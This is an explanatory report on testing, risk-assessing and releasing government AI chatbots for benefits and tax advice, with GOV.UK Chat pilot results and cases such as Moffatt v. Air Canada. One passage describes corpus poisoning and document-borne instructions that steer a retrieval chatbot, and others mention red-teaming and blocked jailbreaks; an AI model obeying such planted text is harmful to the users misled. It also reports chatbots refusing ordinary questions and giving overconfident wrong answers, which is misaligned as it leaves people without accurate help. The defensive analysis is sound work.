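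Prediction-powered inference with separate expert marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point gap it gave was far too large. When a grader is this weak, no formula can make the comparison reliable, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better number.

The same could happen when a team compares an old version of its system with a new one that writes longer answers or uses a different model. Experts should therefore mark a random sample of answers from each version and check that the grader is about equally accurate on both.

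### What an average leaves out

Even a precise accuracy figure can mislead if it covers only the questions that the system answered. Suppose the system answers 88% of in-scope questions and 90% of those answers are accurate. The share of people who get an accurate answer is

$$0.88 \times 0.90 = 0.792$$

or about 79%. Out of 1,000 people with in-scope questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. If a fifth of the accurate answers leave out a fact the person needs, only about 63% of people get an answer that is both accurate and complete.

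A second system might answer every question with 85% accuracy, giving 850 people an accurate answer and 150 an inaccurate one. That is 58 more accurate answers than the first system gives, and 62 more inaccurate ones. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on whether the 120 people the first system turns away can get help by phone.

An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose carers ask 5% of the questions and get accurate answers only half the time, while everyone else gets them 92.1% of the time. Overall accuracy would still be 90%. A random sample of 384 test questions would include about 19 from carers, too few to measure the system's accuracy for them with any precision, so the team needs to add more questions from carers and report the accuracy for that group separately.

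## Assessing the risks and deciding whether to release

A system that answers 90% of questions accurately may be good enough to tell people when an office opens, but unfit to tell them whether they can claim housing benefit. Whoever decides on release needs to know which answers are wrong, what happens to the people who receive them, and what the law requires.

### Why one accuracy threshold is not enough

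Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers about opening hours and 10,000 about entitlement to housing benefit, and 5% of each are wrong. The 500 wrong answers about opening hours waste some people's time, but those people discover the error when they arrive and the office is closed. Of the 500 wrong answers about entitlement, suppose 50 tell an eligible person that they can't claim. If the benefit is worth 200 a month and none of the 50 ever discovers the error, they lose a total of 120,000 in the first year.

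With a single threshold, good results on easy questions can also hide errors on dangerous ones. If developers raise accuracy on opening hours from 95% to 99%, the average for the whole service rises from 95% to 97%, but the 50 people still lose their benefit.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates the risk of a failure into how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams points out that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but don't grade the severity of the errors or measure how easily people catch them. A public body that tests only accuracy also leaves severity and detection unmeasured.

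### A risk table by type of question

The team can fill the gap by rating each type of question separately. The European Commission recently gave EU-funded AI researchers a method for assessing risks to people's rights, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. For each right, researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels, without numerical scores, and they may not average the ratings across rights. The ban on averaging makes sense for a benefits service too, because excellent answers about opening hours don't make up for a wrong answer that costs a carer money.

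The table applies four levels to the imaginary housing benefit service. For likelihood, "low" means under 5% of answers are wrong, "medium" 5% to 10%, "high" 10% to 20% and "very high" more than 20%.

| Question | Likelihood of error | Severity | Who bears the cost | Can it be reversed? | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the office open? | Low | Low | The visitor | Yes, with another visit | Yes, on arrival |
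| Which form do I need? | Low | Low | The claimant and the staff who return the form | Yes, after a delay | Usually, when the form comes back |
| What is the income limit? | Medium | High | People near the limit | Partly, if the agency backdates claims | Only if they apply anyway or read the page |
| I earn 32,000 and look after my mother. Can I claim? | Very high | High | Carers | Partly, if the agency backdates claims | Rarely |
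| How long do I have to appeal? | Medium | Very high | The person who misses the deadline | Often not | Only when it is too late |
| Do I have to repay an overpayment? | High | Very high | People who may already be in debt | Partly | Rarely |
| I have nowhere to sleep tonight. What can I do? | High | Very high | The person and any children | No | Perhaps not in time |

These ratings are guesses. A real team should take the likelihoods from its own test results and ask caseworkers and advice charities about the rest, since they meet the people who received bad advice.

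The last column matters as much as severity, because an error that nobody notices keeps doing harm. For appeal deadlines and repayments, the system can recognise the topic and show a paragraph that staff have written and checked, instead of generating an answer. For someone with nowhere to sleep, it should immediately give the emergency housing number. A cautious team could launch with only the first two rows and add the others as evidence comes in.

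### Estimating how many people are harmed

The table shows where harm is likely, but not how much of it there will be. In an invented example, a service gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 10% are inaccurate. Of the inaccurate answers, 5% are material, meaning that they would change what someone does about money, housing or a deadline. People act on 40% of the material ones without checking. The number of harmful reliances a month is then

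$$100{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 = 200$$

Of 10,000 inaccurate answers each month, 500 are material and people act on 200 of those. People therefore act on 2,400 materially inaccurate answers a year, even though most users would probably describe the service as reliable.

The team can measure the 10% error rate quite precisely, but it may have little idea of the other two percentages. If between 2% and 10% of errors are material, and people act on between 20% and 60% of those, then people act on between 40 and 600 material errors a month. More accuracy testing will hardly narrow that range. It would be more useful to have experts grade the severity of a few hundred errors, and to phone some users and ask what they did next.

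The calculation also leaves out answers that are accurate but incomplete. Suppose 1% of the 90,000 accurate answers omit something that would have changed what the person did, such as the exception for carers. People are less likely to check these answers, because nothing in them is false. If people act on 80% of them, that adds 720 cases of harmful reliance, more than three times the number from false answers.

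A team should then compare the total with the harm that would occur without the system. If wrong advice from the phone line would have harmed 300 of the same people, a system that harms 200 is an improvement, but one that harms 920 is worse. Canada's auditors found that tax agency staff gave many inaccurate answers, so a system could turn out to be either better or worse than the existing service.

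### When to answer and when to decline

The severity of an error also determines how sure the system should be before it answers. Let B be the benefit of a right answer and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with declining to answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile on average when

$$pB - (1-p)C > 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a wrong answer about opening hours does about as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about entitlement does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%. For an appeal deadline, the harm might be 99 times the benefit, which gives a threshold of 99%. To support an accuracy that high with 95% confidence, experts would have to check 299 answers and find no errors, so it is usually cheaper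 to have staff write the text.

The rule treats declining as neither good nor bad, but its effect depends on where people go next. If V is the value of what happens after the system declines, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C+V}{B+C}$$

Suppose B is 1 and C is 9. If a caseworker answers the phone quickly and is usually right, V might be 0.5, and the threshold rises to 95%. If nobody answers and people turn to a worse source, V might be -1, and the threshold falls to 80%. The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot in the British government's GOV.UK app how to reduce inheritance tax, and got no answer however its reviewer worded the question. Declining to answer is reasonable caution if people then consult an adviser, but less so if they ask a chatbot that will answer anything.

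#### Why confidence must be calibrated first

The system can only estimate p, for example from the probability that the model assigns to its answer or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The rule works only if this estimate is calibrated, which means that about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right.

Suppose B is 1, C is 9 and the system reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. If 950 are right, the total benefit is 950 - 50 × 9, or 500. If only 850 are right, it is 850 - 150 × 9, or -500, and declining all 1,000 would have been better. Such overconfidence is a realistic worry because, as Kalai and colleagues noted, the training that turns a language model into an assistant tends to make its probabilities less accurate.

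To calibrate the system, experts grade a sample of its answers. The team then groups the answers by reported confidence and calculates the share that were correct in each group. If 85% of the answers in the "95%" group were correct, the system should treat a score of 95% as 85%, and decline to answer when the threshold is 90%. Each group needs enough answers to give a reliable figure. The team should also calibrate each type of question separately, because a system that is well calibrated on questions about forms can still be badly overconfident on questions about exceptions.

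Calibration doesn't last, either. If the income limit rises and nobody updates the page, the system will give the old figure with the same confidence as before.

### Whether links, warnings and human reviewers catch errors

Most services rely on users to catch the errors that remain. There is little direct evidence on how often people check a government chatbot's answers, but lawyers, who have much stronger reasons to check, often fail to. Courts can punish them for citing cases that don't exist, yet Williams cites a database that has logged more than 2,293 such incidents. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly, so this count doesn't give an error rate. But an invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch, since a search for its name takes seconds.

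Even people who check an answer may be influenced by it. Assessors in the TREC research competition, for example, agreed with GPT-4o more often when they edited its labels than when they labelled from scratch. Someone who opens a long official page to confirm that the limit is 30,000 will probably look for "30,000" and stop reading when they find it.

Links are also better at exposing false statements than omissions. Williams argues that nothing in an answer shows what it has left out, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the research. When Which? asked the GOV.UK chatbot about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline. It didn't mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that new reporting rules apply to landlords who earn more than £50,000.

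A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" also gives people no help in deciding which answers to check, because it appears on every answer, right or wrong. A specific warning helps them decide. Carers who see "This limit does not apply to carers" know to read on, and anyone who sees "I found two pages with different limits" has a reason to phone. Services should still link to their sources, because links let staff trace errors and help the minority of users who read them.

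If staff spent three minutes reviewing each answer before it was sent, 100,000 answers a month would take 5,000 hours, or more than 30 full-time staff. If 3% of questions concern deadlines, repayments or other serious matters, reviewing only those answers would take 150 hours a month, about one full-time job. Reviewers who see only the answer and its sources will miss the same omissions as users, so they also need a list of the facts that the answer must contain.

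Caseworkers who use an assistant are better able to catch wrong answers, because they know the rules and can look at the claimant's file. But a caseworker under pressure to close cases may paste the answer into a letter without checking it. Before relying on caseworkers as a safeguard, a team can plant a few wrong answers during testing and measure how many the caseworkers catch.

### Who is responsible for wrong advice

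The best-known case on chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave him misleading information through its chatbot, and that he relied on the information and lost money as a result. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline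 ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

For a service that relies on links, the most important detail in DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* is that the airline was liable even though its chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

The decision has limits as a precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind courts, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably simpler than a language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and an organisation that deploys a less predictable program is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

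Later developments mostly concern companies as well. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which an American federal judge treated a chatbot as a product and allowed negligence and wrongful-death claims to go ahead, without deciding who was liable. The EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so people there have to rely on older laws.

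#### Why public bodies may escape liability

People who get wrong advice from a government may have less protection than an airline's customers. Which? explains that someone who follows a wrong answer from the GOV.UK chatbot still owes the tax and could face a penalty. Britain's tax authority may be bound by its wrong advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The authority considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the person did, and whether the person would end up worse off. Which? thinks people are unlikely to succeed in holding the authority to the chatbot's answer, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

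American law can be even stricter. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and a government employee gave him a limit based on a rule that Congress had already changed. He relied on that limit and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him money that the law did not allow, whatever its employee had told him.

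Warnings may therefore protect a public body in court without protecting users from the chatbot's errors. A public body that encourages people to use a chatbot should decide before release what it will do for anyone the chatbot misleads. It could waive penalties, accept late claims or pay compensation where the law allows. It also needs to keep each answer, with the passages used to generate it, at least until the deadline for appeal has passed. Otherwise neither side will be able to prove what answer the user received.

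### Personal data and compromised documents

People often disclose personal information when they ask about benefits. For example, "I look after my disabled mother and we're behind on the rent" contains health and financial information about two people, one of whom may not know about the conversation. The team should tell users what not to enter, remove identifying details before storing a question and delete the logs on a fixed date. According to Which?, the GOV.UK app saves conversations for 90 days so that users can return to them and keeps logs for 12 months. It blocks phone numbers and bank details but accepts salaries, which it needs for many answers.

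A short retention period protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate complaints. A public body can let users save a copy of the answer with a reference number, and keep only those copies until the appeal period ends. OMB, the White House budget office, advises American agencies to use contracts to prevent suppliers from training their commercial products on government data without explicit permission.

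The corpus can leak information as well. If someone adds a folder of internal manuals that includes a real claimant's letter, anyone who asks the right question may receive part of that letter. The safest approach is to keep case files out of the system and, if staff need restricted documents, to check each user's permissions before retrieval.

Documents can also carry deliberate attacks. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus may be able to change the system's answers, either by inserting a false rule or by including text that the language model treats as an instruction. A corpus containing only the institution's own published pages is much safer than one that includes public comments, uploaded files or the open web. Staff should restrict who can add or edit pages, log every change and be able to restore an earlier version quickly. No known filter catches every attack, so the system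 should be able to display text but not change records or send messages. This limits the damage a successful attack can do.

### Unequal performance across languages and groups

The same average can hide a very unequal distribution of harm. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 monthly answers in the earlier example go to people who write in a second language. The system gets 20% of their questions wrong, 5% of those errors are material, and these users act on 70% of the material errors because they find the official pages hard to read. This group then receives 10% of the answers but suffers 70 of the 200 harmful reliances, or 35%.

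Language is only one cause of worse answers. People who write very short questions, use dialect or don't know the name of the benefit may also get them. Some of the weaker systems that Das and colleagues tested did worse on citizens' questions than on experts'. Testers should therefore recruit people from the groups that use the service.

Translation adds another step where an answer can go wrong. The system may translate the question, search English pages, and then translate the answer back, and a small error can turn "unless you are a carer" into a requirement to be one. Which? reports that the GOV.UK app doesn't offer translation because the government cannot yet guarantee its accuracy. This avoids giving people wrong translations, but many will paste the answer into an untested translation tool. If an institution leaves out a language, it should at least provide a phone line or page in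 that language.

### What official rules require

The rules that apply to a system in early December 2026 depend heavily on whether it helps make decisions about people or only explains rules to them.

#### United States

Federal agencies have had to follow OMB's memorandum M-25-21 since April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for handling applications for critical benefits. It presumes the same of AI used for translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

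For these systems, agencies must

- test before deployment in a way that reflects real use,
- complete an impact assessment,
- monitor the system after launch,
- train the staff who operate it,
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe,
- offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and
- let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model still has to test it, for example by sending it questions and observing the answers. Agencies had a year to document compliance and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

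There are two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the requirements where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

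Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on how the phrase "principal basis" is read. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact. The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards.

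A public chatbot could fall outside the seven requirements in a similar way, because the person reading the answer decides whether to apply and the agency makes no decision. But someone who doesn't apply because the chatbot wrongly told them they can't claim loses the benefit, just as they would if the agency had refused their application. For questions about eligibility, an agency would be wise to follow the requirements even if its lawyers conclude that it doesn't have to.

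#### European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act already applies to almost every public chatbot. It requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reported that this rule took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules covering public benefits will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

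The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which benefits tools are high-risk. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a person's application for care benefits is high-risk, because it influences the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts for the caseworker, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the caseworker must review them. A tool that suggests suitable services to people without evaluating their eligibility is outside the category. These examples are advice, because the guidelines are not legally binding, according to the law firm commentary ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

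None of the Commission's examples on benefits is a chatbot that answers the public's general questions. A chatbot that explains the income limit is probably not high-risk, but if it asks about someone's income, household and caring duties and then replies "you qualify", it comes closer to evaluating eligibility, even though the authority may never see the result. Clarifying questions that make an answer more accurate could therefore change how the law classifies the system. The Commission's examples on credit suggest they might not, since a tool that helps people fill in a loan application is not high-risk if the lender doesn't use it to assess them. A team should get written legal advice before adding clarifying questions.

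#### United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Government policy, rather than an Act of Parliament, requires central departments and many of the public bodies attached to them to publish a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The record covers what the tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it.

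Data protection law requires a public body to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The Equality Act 2010 also requires public authorities to consider how their services affect groups such as disabled people, which is a strong reason to measure accuracy separately for these groups.

Most other government material is advice, including the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which sets out ten principles. Sector guidance can sound stricter. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) tells care organisations that a member of staff must review any care plan that AI helped to write. When guidance says "must", a team should check which law, if any, imposes the requirement.

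#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launch, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside peer review and a human making the final decision. The directive probably doesn't cover a chatbot that gives the public general information, but it probably does cover an assistant that helps an officer assess a claim. The government's guide to generative AI covers chatbots more broadly, but it is only advisory.

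### The release checklist

Institutions often respond to missing evidence by adding procedures. Williams describes how New York's courts and bar associations tell lawyers to understand AI tools and review their output carefully, although the error rates lawyers would need to do this don't exist. The courts' technology division also approves tools as technologically safe, but this doesn't mean they suit any particular task. A release checklist can fail in the same way if a signature shows only that someone held a meeting. Each line below therefore requires a result, and the person who signs should be able to refuse without harming their career.

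One named senior official should make the final decision, after reading comments from a reviewer who did not help build the system. The approval should have an end date, so that continuing the service requires a new decision.

| Area | Evidence required | Who signs | What blocks release | Limits that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A dated list of pages, with an owner for each | Head of the service | A superseded page, or a topic without an owner | The system answers only on the listed topics |
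| Accuracy and completeness | Expert grades on the final test set for each type of question, with margins of error | A policy expert outside the development team | The lower end of the range is below the minimum set in advance | The system declines types of question that failed |
| Serious errors | 299 expert-graded answers to high-stakes questions | The same policy expert | One serious error | Staff write the text on deadlines and repayments |
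| Declining to answer | Reported confidence compared with measured accuracy, and the share of answerable questions declined | Technical lead | Clear overconfidence near the threshold | The team recalibrates after every change of model |
| Languages and groups | Separate results for each | Equality lead | A group gets clearly worse answers and has no good alternative | The service offers only tested languages |
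| Privacy and security | A data protection assessment and an attack test by outsiders | Security lead, with the data protection officer's advice attached | Outsiders can reach personal records or alter documents | The system cannot open case files or take actions |
| Law | A written classification of the system and copies of required publications | Legal adviser | Any unmet binding duty | New features, such as eligibility questions, need a new classification |
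| Help for users | A staffed phone line, a way to report errors and a policy for people misled | Head of the service | Nobody can correct a wrong answer the same day | The service closes if the phone line cannot cope |
| Final decision | The harm estimate, a comparison with the current service and the independent reviewer's comments | The senior official who accepts the risk | Any unresolved item above | A cap on users and an end date |

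## Running pilots and monitoring the live service

Tests before release can't cover every question people will ask, or show what will happen when pages and models change. A pilot with a limited number of users lets a team find remaining errors while they affect few people. One example is GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, has published findings from several stages of testing it since 2023.

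### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

GDS tested its first prototype in five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. The first three were internal, and officials from across government tried to make the system misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 to the fifth. The team studied the results of each phase before deciding what to do next.

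The Government Digital Service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that its system's answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. The system hallucinated a few times, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It failed to answer some questions because it handled each page whole, and the longest pages did not fit into the model's input. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Every public body will face this problem, because its name both attracts people to the service and makes wrong answers more convincing.

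In November 2024, GDS began a larger pilot for people who run businesses. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that links appeared on selected business pages and a waiting list controlled how many people could use it. A second pilot, inside the GOV.UK phone app, followed in 2025.

| Stage | Users | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | Officials, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited | Not published | GPT-3.5 |
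| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the start |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Soft launch, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 by mid-May | Claude |
| Full launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to everyone who uses the app | Not published | Claude |

During the soft launch, anyone with the app could use the chatbot, but GDS did not advertise it. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the full launch.

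#### How the system works

*GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that the technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes the version in the app pilot. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, then splits the remaining 100,000 or so pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Whenever staff publish or edit a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index, so an edit can reach the chatbot without anyone rebuilding the corpus.

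When a question arrives, one safety filter blocks inappropriate requests, and a language model sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. The retriever compares embeddings, and a re-ranking step favours documents of a more current or relevant type. A second filter checks the generated answer, and the user sees it only if it passes. The whole process takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of the safety filters first.

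In September 2025, before the app pilot, GDS completed a data protection impact assessment, a security review and a technical health check. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also tried to jailbreak the system, that is, to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The institute found the system resilient but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

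### What the pilots found

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the system. With each change, the team tries to improve the system on at least one criterion without making it worse on any other. The last column gives the results from *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS's summary of the two pilots.

| Criterion | What GDS looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
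| Groundedness | Answers strictly follow the retrieved pages | None given |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | 88% of in-scope questions answered |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | 90% |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all necessary details | None given separately |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | None given |
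| Reputational safety | The system avoids inappropriate content | All 508 jailbreak attempts blocked |

GDS tests each change during development with automated graders, which compare the system's answers with ideal ones and score groundedness. Experts then mark samples by hand. The team reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers for the website pilot and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions for the app pilot. Specialists from HMRC, the tax authority, have scored answers about tax.

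Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits both its data scientists and better language models, but it does not separate their effects. Another institution therefore can't tell from these figures whether to copy the retrieval design or buy a newer model. The questions may have changed too, because the first pilot was for businesses and the second was for the general public.

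In the website pilot, some users got no answer because they worded their questions in ways that the system could not answer with confidence. GDS then had the system ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous, which improved the answer rate. Some users also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, but the chatbot can't yet transfer them to one.

User satisfaction hardly changed between the prototype (just under 65%) and the app pilot (64%), although the answers had improved greatly. The pilot figure comes from only 45 survey responses, so the true value could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, a team that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed two years of improvement.

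The filters blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilot, which is good evidence that they work against ordinary misuse. If the attempts were independent, this result supports a jailbreak success rate below about 0.6%. But people who attack a public national service may be more skilled and persistent than those who joined a pilot, and GDS treats jailbreaking as a continuing risk.

### What the published figures leave out

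GDS gives no margin of error for the 90%. In the best case, where experts marked all 1,338 reviewed answers and these were a random sample, chance alone would give a range of about 88% to 92%. GDS says it used a combination of experts and automated tools but does not say what share each marked, and grading errors can shift the figure by several percentage points.

The people in the app pilot were also unusual, because GDS recruited them through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps. They all had Apple devices and were willing to install test software. Someone who is behind on the rent and rarely uses apps may ask different questions and phrase them less clearly.

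There are no results by topic either, so accuracy on some subjects could be much lower than the average. Since the soft launch, demand has been strongest for tax, driving and benefits, and mistakes about tax and benefits can be expensive.

The most serious gap in the figures is that they count every inaccurate answer equally, regardless of severity, so nobody outside GDS can estimate how much harm the inaccurate 10% of answers cause.

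If the 90% refers only to answers the system gave, the two headline figures imply that about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. GDS also says the chatbot scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't name the assistants or publish their scores.

GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the full launch, said that performance since March had matched the pilot. It gave no new accuracy figure, and none seems to have appeared since.

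### Tests by outsiders

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May 2026 with common tax questions. One of the good answers in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) was to a question about whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income alone requires a return only if it is above £10,000, but that other factors could still make one necessary.

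In another answer, the chatbot wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value even though they received no money. Someone who relied on this answer could give away a house and then receive a large tax bill.

A third answer was right for only some people. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return their winter fuel payment, a government contribution to heating bills. The chatbot began with "No", but the rule depends on total taxable income, and the limit is £35,000. A pensioner who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would be over it. The answer went on to suggest checking total income, but LITRG warns that some users may read only the first line.

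The tax expert Dan Neidle found similar problems. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) cites a report in The Times that Neidle had received misleading answers about capital gains tax and the income thresholds for tax-free childcare. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the exact wording. The consumer group Which?, whose tests came up in the discussion of links and warnings, found another tax answer that left out important conditions.

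LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was probably below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. It did not publish a score, and people who test a chatbot tend to choose questions they expect to be difficult. These tests therefore can't show that the 90% figure is wrong, but they do show that after two years of testing, the public version made serious errors on common questions about large sums of money.

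### Whether an incomplete answer does less harm

GDS had given a partial defence in March, explaining that when assessors mark an answer as inaccurate, the chatbot has often answered some parts of the question but not others. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards for published content on GOV.UK. Many of the studies of legal tools marked less strictly and would have passed a true answer with an important omission. Some of the 10% may therefore be harmless.

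But the winter fuel answer shows that this is not very reassuring. Its first line left out the condition that decides whether the "No" is true. Leaving out the exception for carers is the same kind of mistake. Omitting a rule can also make an answer plainly false, as it did for the person who wanted to give a house to their sister.

The harm depends on whether the user can see that something is missing. Suppose someone asks how to claim housing benefit and whether it affects their pension. An answer that covers the claim and adds "I could not find guidance on pensions" is incomplete, but the person knows what to look up next. GDS designed the chatbot to give such partial answers when GOV.UK lacks a full one. An answer that covers the claim without mentioning the gap is worse, and answering "No" when the correct answer is "it depends" is worse still.

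GDS could settle the matter by sorting its inaccurate answers into those that are false, those that are incomplete without a warning and those that are incomplete with one, and grading the harm of each. Until it does, the explanation is a reason to think that fewer than 10% of answers are false, but not that the service is less risky than the 10% figure suggests.

Graders can also check for the problem in the winter fuel case by reading only the first sentence of each answer and marking whether someone who stopped there would be misled. If so, the developers can change the prompt so that the first sentence includes the condition, as in "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

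### What happened in other governments

Other governments have published much less about how well their chatbots work, but their experiences show what can go wrong after launch.

#### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reported that the site bases its answers on official government sources and that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The reliance on official sources suggests retrieval but doesn't prove it, since developers could also instruct a model to search the open web and prefer official sites.

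The chatbot's answers changed within a day. On 29 September, when asked about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it answered that official assessments had not found enough to change the outcome. On 30 September, it answered the same question by stating that it did not comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted President Trump's claim about record inflation. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users were getting answers about the election while others got refusals.

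A deliberate change is the most obvious explanation, and the answers may have been mixed because the change reached users at different times. But a language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. A public body can avoid this kind of suspicion by publishing a dated log of changes to the system, including any topic it tells the chatbot to refuse.

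The doctor and journalist Céline Gounder also tested the chatbot for CBS News around its launch. She asked it 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). A test of that size can show that errors exist, but it gives little information about how common they are. Even 37 right answers out of 37 would have been compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%. Because the system was changing at the time, her results may not apply to the current version.

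Gounder also notes that the health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If one of these agencies publishes something false, a groundedness check will pass an answer that repeats it. Reference answers for health questions therefore need input from experts outside the agency that wrote the pages.

#### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore began testing Chat.Gov.SG with the public in August 2026. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* says the chatbot summarises information from official websites, which again suggests that it uses retrieval but does not confirm it. The chatbot does not assess eligibility or submit applications, and the page warns that translations may not be fully accurate. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) adds that the chatbot does not replace helplines or officers.

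These are sensible limits, but they may be hard to maintain. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* says that the chatbot, developed with OpenAI, makes recommendations based on people's needs and circumstances. Someone who describes their income and family and then receives a recommendation for a benefit may well conclude that they qualify for it. Testers should check whether such an answer is true and also ask users what they think it means.

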